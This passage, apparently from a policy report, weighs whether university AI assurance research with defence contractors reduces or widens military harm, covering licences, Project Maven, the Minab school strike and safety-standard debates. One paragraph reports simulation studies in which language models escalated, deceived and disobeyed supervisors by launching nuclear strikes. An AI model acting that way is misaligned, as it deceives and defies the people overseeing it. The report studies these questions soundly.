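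Bavaria's ban on university civil clauses is still in force, but the Bavarian Constitutional Court did not decide whether it is constitutional. *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) dismissed this part of the case as inadmissible because the applicants had not shown how the ban might violate a fundamental right. The court reasoned that the ban applies only to universities, so individual researchers may still limit themselves to civilian work, while those who want to do military research have more freedom because their university can no longer stop them.

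The court added that universities cannot rely on academic freedom to defend civil clauses, because the clauses exclude some research rather than protect the independence of research. It did not decide whether the ban infringes universities' separate right to govern themselves, because only a university or faculty could bring that claim and none was among the applicants (*Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

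The applicants did win against another provision of the same law, which obliged universities to work with the German armed forces whenever the state's science ministry found this necessary for national security. The court struck it down because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. A milder rule, that universities should cooperate with the armed forces, remains valid.

A university in Munich therefore cannot adopt a general rule that keeps it out of the monitor project, but a professor there can decline to join. The state government told the court that universities may still name non-military research as their main focus. It is less clear whether a Bavarian university could sign a contract limiting a single project to civil uses.

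### Terms in a consortium agreement

Partners in a joint project normally sign an agreement before they start, and it can include conditions that no regulator would impose. The Human Brain Project's opinion recommended considering conditions for working with institutions that receive military funding. Five kinds of term would matter most for the monitor.

The agreement could name the airport chatbot as the only test case and require every partner's consent to add another. The shared attacks, training data and alarm thresholds would then suit civilian work, and the contractor would have to pay for its own military versions, which would slow it down but not stop it.

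Universities usually insist on a right to publish, and companies on a short delay so that they can apply for patents. If the contractor could block publication altogether, it might become the only company with the best results. An unconditional right to publish prevents this by making the results available to everyone, including other arms manufacturers.

Patent owners routinely grant field-of-use licences, which allow an invention to be used only for certain purposes. For example, a company may be allowed to sell a drug for animals but not for people. The university could similarly let the contractor use the university's share of the monitor in air traffic products but not in weapons. The partners would have to define the limit carefully, because a program that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon, even if officers choose targets from its summaries. The contractor would keep the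 rights to whatever it wrote itself, unless the agreement said otherwise.

The contractor could promise to tell its partners each year which products contain the monitor. These reports would provide the evidence of transfer that is now missing. Secrecy laws might prevent the contractor from naming a classified system, but the partners could agree to be told only whether any defence product uses the monitor. Outsiders don't know even that much about the tools from Confiance.ai.

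A university could reserve the right to withdraw if the project takes on a military use case. The other partners would normally keep the rights they already had, which they need to finish the work. The threat to leave is therefore strongest before the university has delivered much. The project agreement could also let individual researchers move to other tasks without losing their jobs.

All five terms bind only those who sign them. To enforce them, a university might have to sue a company that funds its doctoral students, and prove what a secret product contains. An independent auditor with a security clearance could help prove this, if the contractor agreed to one at the start.

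The field-of-use limit is also weak if the partners release the monitor as open source, because the contractor can then download the public version like anyone else. The agreement could forbid that too, but the contractor would have little reason to sign if every other arms manufacturer could still use the monitor.

### Why open-source licences cannot exclude armies

A software licence is the copyright owner's permission to use a program, unlike an export licence, which comes from a government. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the standard definition of an open-source licence, which does not allow a licence to exclude any person, group or field of activity. A licence that forbids military use is therefore not open source, even if it lets everyone else copy and change the code freely.

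The rule makes it easier to combine software by different authors. A modern program can contain hundreds of components. If one author prohibited use by armies, another use in animal testing and a third use by oil companies, anyone who combined their work would have to obey all three restrictions, and a hospital might need a lawyer before installing an update. Critics object that the rule makes authors give up their main legal means of preventing uses they abhor.

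The European Trustworthy AI Association promises freedom of use for its tools, so a version of the monitor whose licence excluded armies would not fit in its catalogue. Its supplier might also lose the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source tools.

### Responsible-AI licences

Some developers have given up the open-source label to keep some control over how their models are used. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people copy, change and share a model, but forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The forbidden uses include spreading false information to harm people and giving medical advice. A similar licence for the monitor could forbid its use in targeting.

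Meta similarly prohibits military applications in the terms of use for its Llama models. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. Because an owner can waive its own restrictions, a restriction on the monitor would be somewhat more durable if several partners owned the code and all of them had to agree to an exception.

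Courts can enforce conditions in a free licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that a company which ignored the conditions of an open-source licence for model railway software could be liable for copyright infringement. But those conditions concerned crediting the authors and marking changes, which anyone could check by looking at the company's product. A ban on military use is harder to enforce for several reasons:

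- The authors would need evidence from inside a military system.
- Copyright protects the code but not the method, so a contractor could read the paper and write its own version.
- It is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.
- American law allows only a claim for money when the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, infringes a copyright. No court could order the Pentagon to stop using the monitor.

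Control over updates may give the authors more power than the licence does. Boulanin and colleagues report that some companies cancel the licences of customers who break their rules, or refuse them software upgrades. Withholding updates would have little effect on a mathematical proof, which stays true without maintenance, but a monitor becomes less useful as attackers invent new tricks. The partners could publish the code as open source and supply new attacks and updates only to users who sign a contract excluding weapons. An army could still run the public version, but it would have to keep it up to date itself, as would any hospital that did not sign.

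## Does better assurance reduce harm or widen the use of autonomous weapons?

Even if a university cannot keep its monitor out of a targeting system, it can still consider what effect the monitor would have there. Supporters of joint research with defence contractors expect it to reduce the number of mistakes per attack, while critics expect it to lead to more attacks, and the same project can do both.

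### The harm-reduction argument

The case for the research has four premises:

- Armed forces will use AI whether or not civilian researchers help them.
- Failures of military AI kill people.
- Robustness, verification and assurance methods make such failures rarer.
- If armies use reliable systems more often, the increase will not cancel the gain.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, shares most of this view. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability* describes a project that takes states' investment in military AI as given and warns that "mistakes on the battlefield can have dire consequences". Its staff work directly with Pentagon officials, military laboratories and the arms industry on better ways to test AI. The project is supported by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds civilian AI safety research. CNAS does not discuss whether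 better testing would lead armies to use AI more.

There is good evidence that armed forces will use AI anyway. Google was the first technology partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. It left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Google's departure did not stop the programme. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The evidence is weaker for weapons that select and attack targets without a person, because Maven recommends targets and people approve them.

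Failures can clearly kill, but it is much less clear how many deaths come from errors in the model. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article from Argentina's national defence university, cites specialists who say Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a wrong label leads to a death only if nobody corrects it before the attack. Deaths can also result from old data, bad orders or a missile that misses.

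Robustness and verification methods reduce errors in laboratory tests, though a robustness certificate covers only very small changes to an image. No one has published figures comparing the combat records of systems tested with these methods and similar systems tested without them. Better assurance plausibly reduces harm, because testers can find faults before a system is used in war, but nobody outside the armed forces can say how large the effect is.

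### The enablement argument

The case against the research is that a lack of assurance holds back the deployment of military AI, that the research removes this obstacle, and that wider deployment causes harm that reliability does not prevent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepted the first of these claims in a 2018 white paper for the defence community, writing that "robustness and safety research is a precondition to many types of military applications". EFF still wanted armed forces to pay for such research and share the results openly, while keeping AI away from target selection and fire control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues come closer to the whole argument in a 2024 paper. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the 2024 paper calls on universities to set up safeguards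 against harmful uses of AI and on researchers to examine where their work may end up.

Contractors also describe assurance as a condition of deployment, although they mean it as a reason to do the research. Juliette Mattioli of Thales, who chaired Confiance.ai's steering committee, spoke at a French workshop on defence AI in 2024. In her slides, *Quels enjeux technologiques pour une IA de défense ?*, she calls trustworthy AI a "condition nécessaire" for deploying AI in critical systems. She lists military uses including drone swarms and the detection and engagement of targets that are hard to see on radar. A later slide shows the Confiance.ai catalogue, with 32 open-source components and 26 whose intellectual property belonged entirely to the programme. The slides don't link any component to a weapon, but they show that a contractor presented the programme's results to a military audience.

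Maven's early history is evidence against the claim that a lack of assurance holds back deployment. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, draws on a book about the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. She writes that in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected less than 30% of objects correctly, and at times less than 10%. The Pentagon used them anyway. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts.

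Whether better assurance widens use probably depends on whether an authority can block a system that lacks evidence. An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a certifying authority before a new system flies, so missing evidence can delay it for years. A commander can start using a program that suggests targets on a screen as soon as someone installs it. The argument that assurance enables wider use is therefore stronger for the equipment that Thales, Safran and Naval Group build than for language models in an intelligence platform.

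Better assurance also speeds up deployment only if nothing else is delaying it. Mattioli's slides mention several other difficulties, including scarce data, limits on size and power, rules of engagement, and explanations that suit the operator. A better robustness test will not bring a drone swarm into service sooner if the swarm still needs a new radio.

The claim that reliability does not prevent some harms has the best support of the three. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. One passenger, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been on their way home from an olive press.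 The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the model still worked correctly, because there was a vehicle, and a more accurate detector would have found it too.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that armies currently use targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may be unable to keep up.

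Reliable systems can also interact badly. EFF's white paper compares this to the stock market crash of 2010, in which one trader's actions set off reactions among much larger automated trading systems. Two armies' missile defence systems could each meet all their requirements and still treat the other's automatic response as the start of an attack. Neither army could find the problem by testing only its own system.

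Fujimoto and Benz cite more direct evidence of escalation from language models. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, five models played the leaders of simulated countries and chose among actions such as trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at the start, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found deception and catastrophic actions in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. These models are now old, and the simulations were very different from real military command. The results are a reason not to give such models command, but just as much a reason to do safety research, because developers might be able to train out the tendency to escalate.

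### A break-even calculation

Better assurance can make each use of a weapon safer and still increase the total number of mistaken attacks. Suppose an army uses a targeting system 1,000 times a year, and 2% of those uses end in an attack on the wrong target, which makes 20 wrong attacks. Better assurance then reduces the error rate to 0.5%, which leads commanders to use the system 6,000 times a year. The army now attacks 30 wrong targets a year.

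The number of errors stays the same if use rises fourfold, to 4,000. In general, if the error rate falls from *r*₁ to *r*₂, the number of errors falls only if use grows by a factor of less than *r*₁/*r*₂.

This comparison assumes that the army would have stayed at 1,000 uses without better methods, and that the 5,000 extra attacks would not have happened at all. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. In each row, the army with better methods uses the system 6,000 times with an error rate of 0.5%.

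| What the army would do without better methods | Wrong attacks without them | Wrong attacks with them |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system 1,000 times | 20 | 30 |
| Use it 6,000 times anyway, with 2% errors | 120 | 30 |
| Use it 1,000 times and make 5,000 attacks by older means, with 3% errors | 170 | 30 |

Critics of the research are thinking of the case in the first row, while supporters are thinking of one of the others. Small changes can reverse the result. If only one in 15 of the extra 5,000 uses replaced an attack by older means, the army would have made 30 wrong attacks either way. The two sides' factual disagreement is therefore about whether AI adds attacks or replaces worse ones, and how much of any increase is due to assurance.

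Counting only errors overstates the benefit of better assurance, because attacks on the right target can also kill bystanders. Suppose an attack on the wrong target kills two civilians on average, and one in 20 attacks on the right target kills one. The army's 1,000 uses with a 2% error rate then kill 89 civilians, 49 of them in attacks on the right target. Its 6,000 uses with a 0.5% error rate kill about 359. Deaths per use fall by only a third, from 0.089 to 0.060, so total deaths increase once use exceeds about 1.5 times its original level, rather than four times.

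### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Real data on this question are rare, because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. Somalia offers a rough comparison. Airwars, which records civilian harm, has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Manson dates Maven's arrival to December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts for the two years on either side:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
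|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. To keep total deaths at 25, the military would have had to reduce deaths per strike by more than half.

Maven may have had little to do with the rise in civilian deaths. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the military no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and private contractors did more of the work. In The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence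 that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of assurance, because the first Maven models were unreliable. But it shows that strikes can more than double within two years for political reasons, without any improvement in reliability. If an army's use of a system grows that fast for reasons other than reliability, the table's second row applies, and better methods save lives.

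### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

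The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed the whole compound as military. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

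A more robust image classifier would not have corrected this record, because it could have recognised a playground only if someone had given it a recent image and asked it to check. A verification theorem would not have helped either, because it would have rested on the false assumption that the records were up to date. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

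When it struck the school in Minab, the US military already had a monitor that warns of old data. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency". The alerts were part of the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The failure thus came after the monitor had detected the problem. A designer could make the software hold back any target with an old record until a second officer confirms it with a new image, but commanders in a hurry might then ask for a way around this check.

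Assurance could have helped most by reducing over-reliance on Maven. The military entered the Minab site into the system with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day of the war. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why. An assurance case has to specify what a system checks and what people must check themselves. Testers could also have planted a few outdated records among the candidates and counted how many Maven recommended as targets. Either step might have revealed the misunderstanding before the war.

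Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because a program can meet all its requirements and still lack a check that its users assume it has. Verification would not reveal the missing check, but validation might.

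After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. If the functions work, they are the best evidence in this case for the harm-reduction argument, because they suggest that developers could have built such a check before the war. They also fit the enablement argument, because the military responded to over-reliance on AI by using more of it, and commanders who trust the new check may feel able to keep up the same pace.

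That pace left people little time to notice errors. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken one person about a week of round-the-clock work. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which armed forces must take however good their software is.

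More reliable software can make human review worse. Suppose a system recommends the wrong target 2% of the time and reviewers catch three-quarters of those errors. Wrong targets then get through in 0.5% of cases. If developers cut the system's error rate to 0.5% but reviewers stop looking closely and catch none of the errors, the same share gets through, and the only gain is speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They will find this harder if the machine is nearly always right.

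### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Two days before the strike on Minab, Anthropic refused to change its contract with the Pentagon, partly for reasons of reliability. The company wanted to exclude the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

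Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he wrote that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei also argued that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

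According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it would contract only with AI companies that agree to "any lawful use". It threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply chain risk, and force it to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) also describes a demand for unrestricted use, with a deadline the next day. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes.

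In this dispute, Anthropic withheld its product from use in a weapon because the product lacked assurance. The research it proposed was meant to help provide that assurance, so success would have removed one of its two reasons for refusing, as critics of such research predict. Its other reason, the need for oversight and guardrails, would have remained, but Amodei presents these too as things that someone could build.

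The Pentagon's behaviour supports the other side. It wanted the restriction removed without waiting for the research, which suggests that unreliable models could enter weapons if a supplier allowed it. Parnell's statement is evidence against this, since a department that does not want such weapons would not put an unreliable model in one. The Pentagon may have objected mainly to a supplier setting limits on military decisions. It did not take up the offer, but this is weak evidence that it is indifferent to reliability, because it pays for similar research elsewhere, including through DARPA.

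The restriction did not cover the kind of use involved in Minab. Anthropic already supplied Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times article in the Oman Observer, however, says that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In both accounts, a person made the final decision, so the weapons were not fully autonomous. A company can therefore refuse to supply models for autonomous weapons and still contribute to a large increase in the number of attacks.

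### People who want to fool the machine

Both arguments assume that a model's errors are bad for civilians, but some civilians depend on those errors. A protester may wear make-up that confuses face recognition, and a family may hide its car from a drone under a patterned sheet. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, so it can work against these civilians as well as against attackers.

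Kendra Albert and colleagues argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that governments can use defences against adversarial attacks to suppress dissent and to hinder people who want to investigate how a system works. They recommend learning from efforts to protect human rights in the commercial spyware market.

A lower error rate itself harms these people, so the break-even calculation does not apply to them. If a camera recognises 99% of protesters instead of 90%, the share who escape recognition falls from one in 10 to one in 100, even if the police use the camera no more often.

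Robustness can also protect civilians from a weapon. EFF's white paper describes a turtle with markings that made computer vision systems classify it as a rifle. Someone could use the same technique to make an ambulance look like a rocket launcher, and a robust classifier would be less likely to make that mistake. Robustness helps civilians who are safer when the system identifies them correctly. That usually includes ambulance drivers, if the army obeys the laws of war, but not dissidents hiding from the army.

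The available defences work better against some of these tricks than others. A certificate of robustness to tiny pixel changes barely affects someone who covers half their face. Training against printed patches, like those in DARPA's APRICOT dataset, is a bigger threat to people who rely on patterned clothing. Researchers could consider this when choosing which attacks to defend against, but they would have to give up some protection against hostile attackers who use the same patterns.

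### Verification for arms control

Verification research might also help states agree to limit military AI, a benefit that the harm-reduction argument usually leaves out. States rarely accept limits on weapons unless they can check that the other side complies. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

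AI has no comparable signal, because two outwardly identical drones can carry different software, and nothing about their shape or radiation shows which one needs a human's permission to fire. Fujimoto and Benz add that research into the internal workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They conclude that arms control is unprepared for military AI, and want AI researchers to help lead the work on it.

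Some civilian methods could help verify a treaty that required a human to authorise every shot an armed drone fires. Compliance would be easier to prove than most properties of a neural network, because engineers can put the requirement into a small piece of ordinary software between the network and the weapon. An inspector could check the proof, then compare a digital fingerprint of the approved software with that of the software on the drone. Tamper-resistant records could later show whether a person had authorised each shot.

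Engineers developed assurance methods for owners who want to find faults in their own systems, but a state that wants to cheat could show inspectors the approved software and replace it afterwards. It could also connect the authorisation signal to a timer instead of a person. No proof about the software would reveal either deception, and inspectors cannot monitor every drone continuously.

States would also have to decide how much to show each other. Help Net Security suggests starting with an agreement on sharing model weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that no state has to hand over everything. Inspectors could also measure how much computing power each side devotes to military AI, much as they monitor nuclear material. This might reveal the training of a very large model, but it is unlikely to reveal the training of a target recogniser small enough to fit on a missile.

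Less formal cooperation would be easier. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control, and suggest confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being open with each other without agreeing on limits. Sharing robustness research could be one such measure. EFF argued in 2018 that it was against American interests for Russia to deploy autonomous weapons that react unpredictably to situations missing from their training data, and vice versa. CSIA plans to make both a public catalogue of methods and company-specific versions. EFF's argument is a reason to prefer the public catalogue, although it would also give every army the means to build a more effective weapon.

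Governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. A treaty might not cover the systems most used today. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion at the United Nations includes only systems that both select and strike a target. Under that definition, inspectors could one day examine a drone that fires by itself, but not Maven, which recommended the school in Minab as a target to a person who approved the strike.

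## Does joint work weaken safety standards, and who is responsible?

A civilian project can affect weapons even if none of them uses its methods, because it can change what engineers and officials accept as proof that a system is safe. If that happens, or if one of the project's methods helps a weapon kill the wrong people, the researchers may be partly responsible.

### The co-option argument

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, accuse the AI safety field of lowering military standards. Their argument has four premises:

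- Engineers can call a system safe only by comparing it with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to act.
- In a democracy, representatives and regulators should set this threshold, and engineers should only measure the risk.
- AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its thresholds.
- Officials who know the vocabulary from older standards may therefore approve military systems that nobody has shown to be safe.

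Khlaaf and West's main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power, and helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 per year, roughly the level people accept in everyday life. He did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West reject competition with China as a reason to do without thresholds.

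Engineers now express some thresholds as safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective function, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail when needed. At level 1 it may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at level 4 no more than 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that a function meets its limit takes about 30 tests without a failure for level 1 and about 30,000 for level 4. The 30 images of freshly camouflaged missile batteries in the earlier example would barely be enough for level 1.

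Khlaaf and West give several examples of borrowed terms. A safety case is traditionally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a given threshold in a particular use. Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this by deriving a robustness target from the safety case. A red team in cybersecurity stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, but red-teaming in AI has come to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, often with no particular use in mind.

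They also describe Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. They say the task force looked at models' general capabilities instead of their fitness for specific tasks, and that it was replaced by a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". In a separate post, the AI Now Institute calls for a moratorium on military uses of AI until there is enough evidence that the systems are fit for use.

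### How well the premises hold up

Independent work supports the premise about vocabulary. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI developers' safety cases with those in aviation and nuclear power. They find that AI developers mostly argue that a model is safe because tests before release found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is considered safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related criticism, drawing on system safety, a discipline that studies organisations as well as machines.

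Developers also do not always explain how they would show that they meet their own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% for its evidence that its safeguards were good enough, partly because the developer had listed only "potential" tests.

One reply is that AI safety is not simply a branch of engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating it as one would exclude projects that belong to the field. That argument may justify using the word "safety" more broadly in research on chatbots, but it does not help an official decide whether a missile is ready for service.

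The historical premise is weaker, because Starr had a career in the nuclear industry and the limit of 1 in 10,000 was his own recommendation. The example shows that engineers can state a threshold in numbers, but not that the public chose that limit.

The last premise is a prediction. Khlaaf and West write that the borrowed terms "can mislead" the people who manage risk, but they do not name a weapon approved for this reason. Officials may also accept the risks knowingly. In a January 2026 memo quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon accepts that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The same memo gives the priority projects of the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, six months to produce a first demonstration by users (Department of War, 2026). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth,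 listed test and evaluation among the "barriers" that the department was "blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

This supports Khlaaf and West's view that talk of an arms race lowers standards, but not their view that borrowed vocabulary is to blame, because the department openly chose speed over assurance. Supporters of that choice argue that technological inferiority is the greatest danger, as did one side in a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. But another memo, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, makes reliability and robustness conditions of contracts. It also brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration had relied on voluntary tests through NIST, a civilian body.

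The best reply to the co-option argument is that contractors know more about certification than AI companies do. Khlaaf and West take their examples of borrowed terms from companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, not from Thales or Airbus. Aircraft manufacturers must assign an assurance level to each software function, with stricter checks where a failure would have worse consequences. Armed forces have also helped develop the practice of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined and rejected "risk cases", a method that an influential paper on AI safety cases later recommended.

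Feakins and colleagues want safety engineers and AI researchers to work together more closely, and a consortium with contractors is one way to do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already draws on aviation and nuclear power when it recommends that auditors check whether an AI company looks for hidden faults before they cause an accident.

The reply is convincing for the French consortia, which built on operational design domains and engineering processes from critical industries. It is less convincing for a partnership like that of OpenAI and Anduril, who named no tests. Contractors also earn money sooner if certification is quick, so they may not argue for strict rules for AI despite their experience with such rules elsewhere.

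### Safety-critical and mission-critical systems

The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI is a good test of the co-option argument because employees of several contractors helped write it. Its method is much closer to traditional safety engineering than the AI companies' frameworks are. Developers identify risks before the design is final, link each risk to measurable properties, and check during trials whether their countermeasures work.

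The paper lists 45 such properties, from accuracy to recoverability, but proposes no general limit on risk. Stakeholders are supposed to understand and accept the remaining risk. The complaint about missing thresholds therefore applies to the white paper, but the complaint about borrowed vocabulary mostly does not.

For models that armed forces update overnight, the agency wants the certifying authorities to formalise a trade-off of "the safety of the system and its users" against the mission and the aims of the war. An appendix uses definitions from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E to separate safety-critical functions, whose failure could cause a severe accident, from mission-critical functions, which an armed force needs to achieve its aim.

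A switch that stops a missile from firing while the aircraft is on the ground is a safety feature because it prevents accidents. Stealth, armour and flares protect the aircraft from enemy fire. The agency classes this protection as mission-critical and says it does not contribute to the aircraft's overall safety, even though it may save the crew's lives.

The idea of trading safety against the mission did not begin with AI. MIL-STD-882E defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Khlaaf and West cite this standard as an example of established practice, so the practice they want to preserve already allows this trade-off.

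Overnight retraining means the compromise has to be made much more often. An authority that certifies a new radar can spend months deciding how much risk to accept. If a squadron retrains its target detector every night, someone has to make a similar decision by morning, with little evidence and with pilots waiting. A fixed threshold would help most here, because it would prevent the people under pressure from changing how much risk is acceptable.

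### Whose safety the standards protect

The users in the agency's trade-off are the pilots and operators. Other friendly forces are included indirectly, because they depend on the mission's success. Civilians near the target are not included, although the agency addresses them elsewhere by requiring systems to comply with humanitarian law and listing war crimes among the possible consequences of unlawful use.

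Suppose 20 camouflaged missile batteries are hidden in an area with 2,000 farm vehicles, some of them parked under trees or nets. A squadron retrains its detector overnight, with these results:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Missile batteries missed | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Farm vehicles wrongly marked as batteries | 2 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |

The update makes the crew safer, because the detector warns it of eight more batteries, and makes the mission more likely to succeed. An authority that considered only these two sides of the agency's trade-off would approve it. But ten times as many farmers now depend on a person noticing the mistake before an attack. To catch this, the authority would have to record civilian risk separately and set a limit for it.

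Khlaaf and West define safety more broadly, to include human lives, the environment and military equipment. They argue that unreliable AI endangers both soldiers and civilians. That is true of a system that fails at random, but the two groups' interests conflict when a developer has to choose between missed batteries and false alarms. Khlaaf and West recognise part of this problem when they ask governments to decide "to whom safety is afforded".

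Some military researchers include compliance with the law in their definition of safety. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test for language models based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulation. The researchers used three families of models to draft 519 multiple-choice questions from the official texts, checked the questions by hand, and tested 21 models. One question describes an attack on an important target that is likely to kill 15 civilians. A model that rules out any attack that kills civilians gets this question wrong, because the correct answer is that the attack may proceed, but only if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

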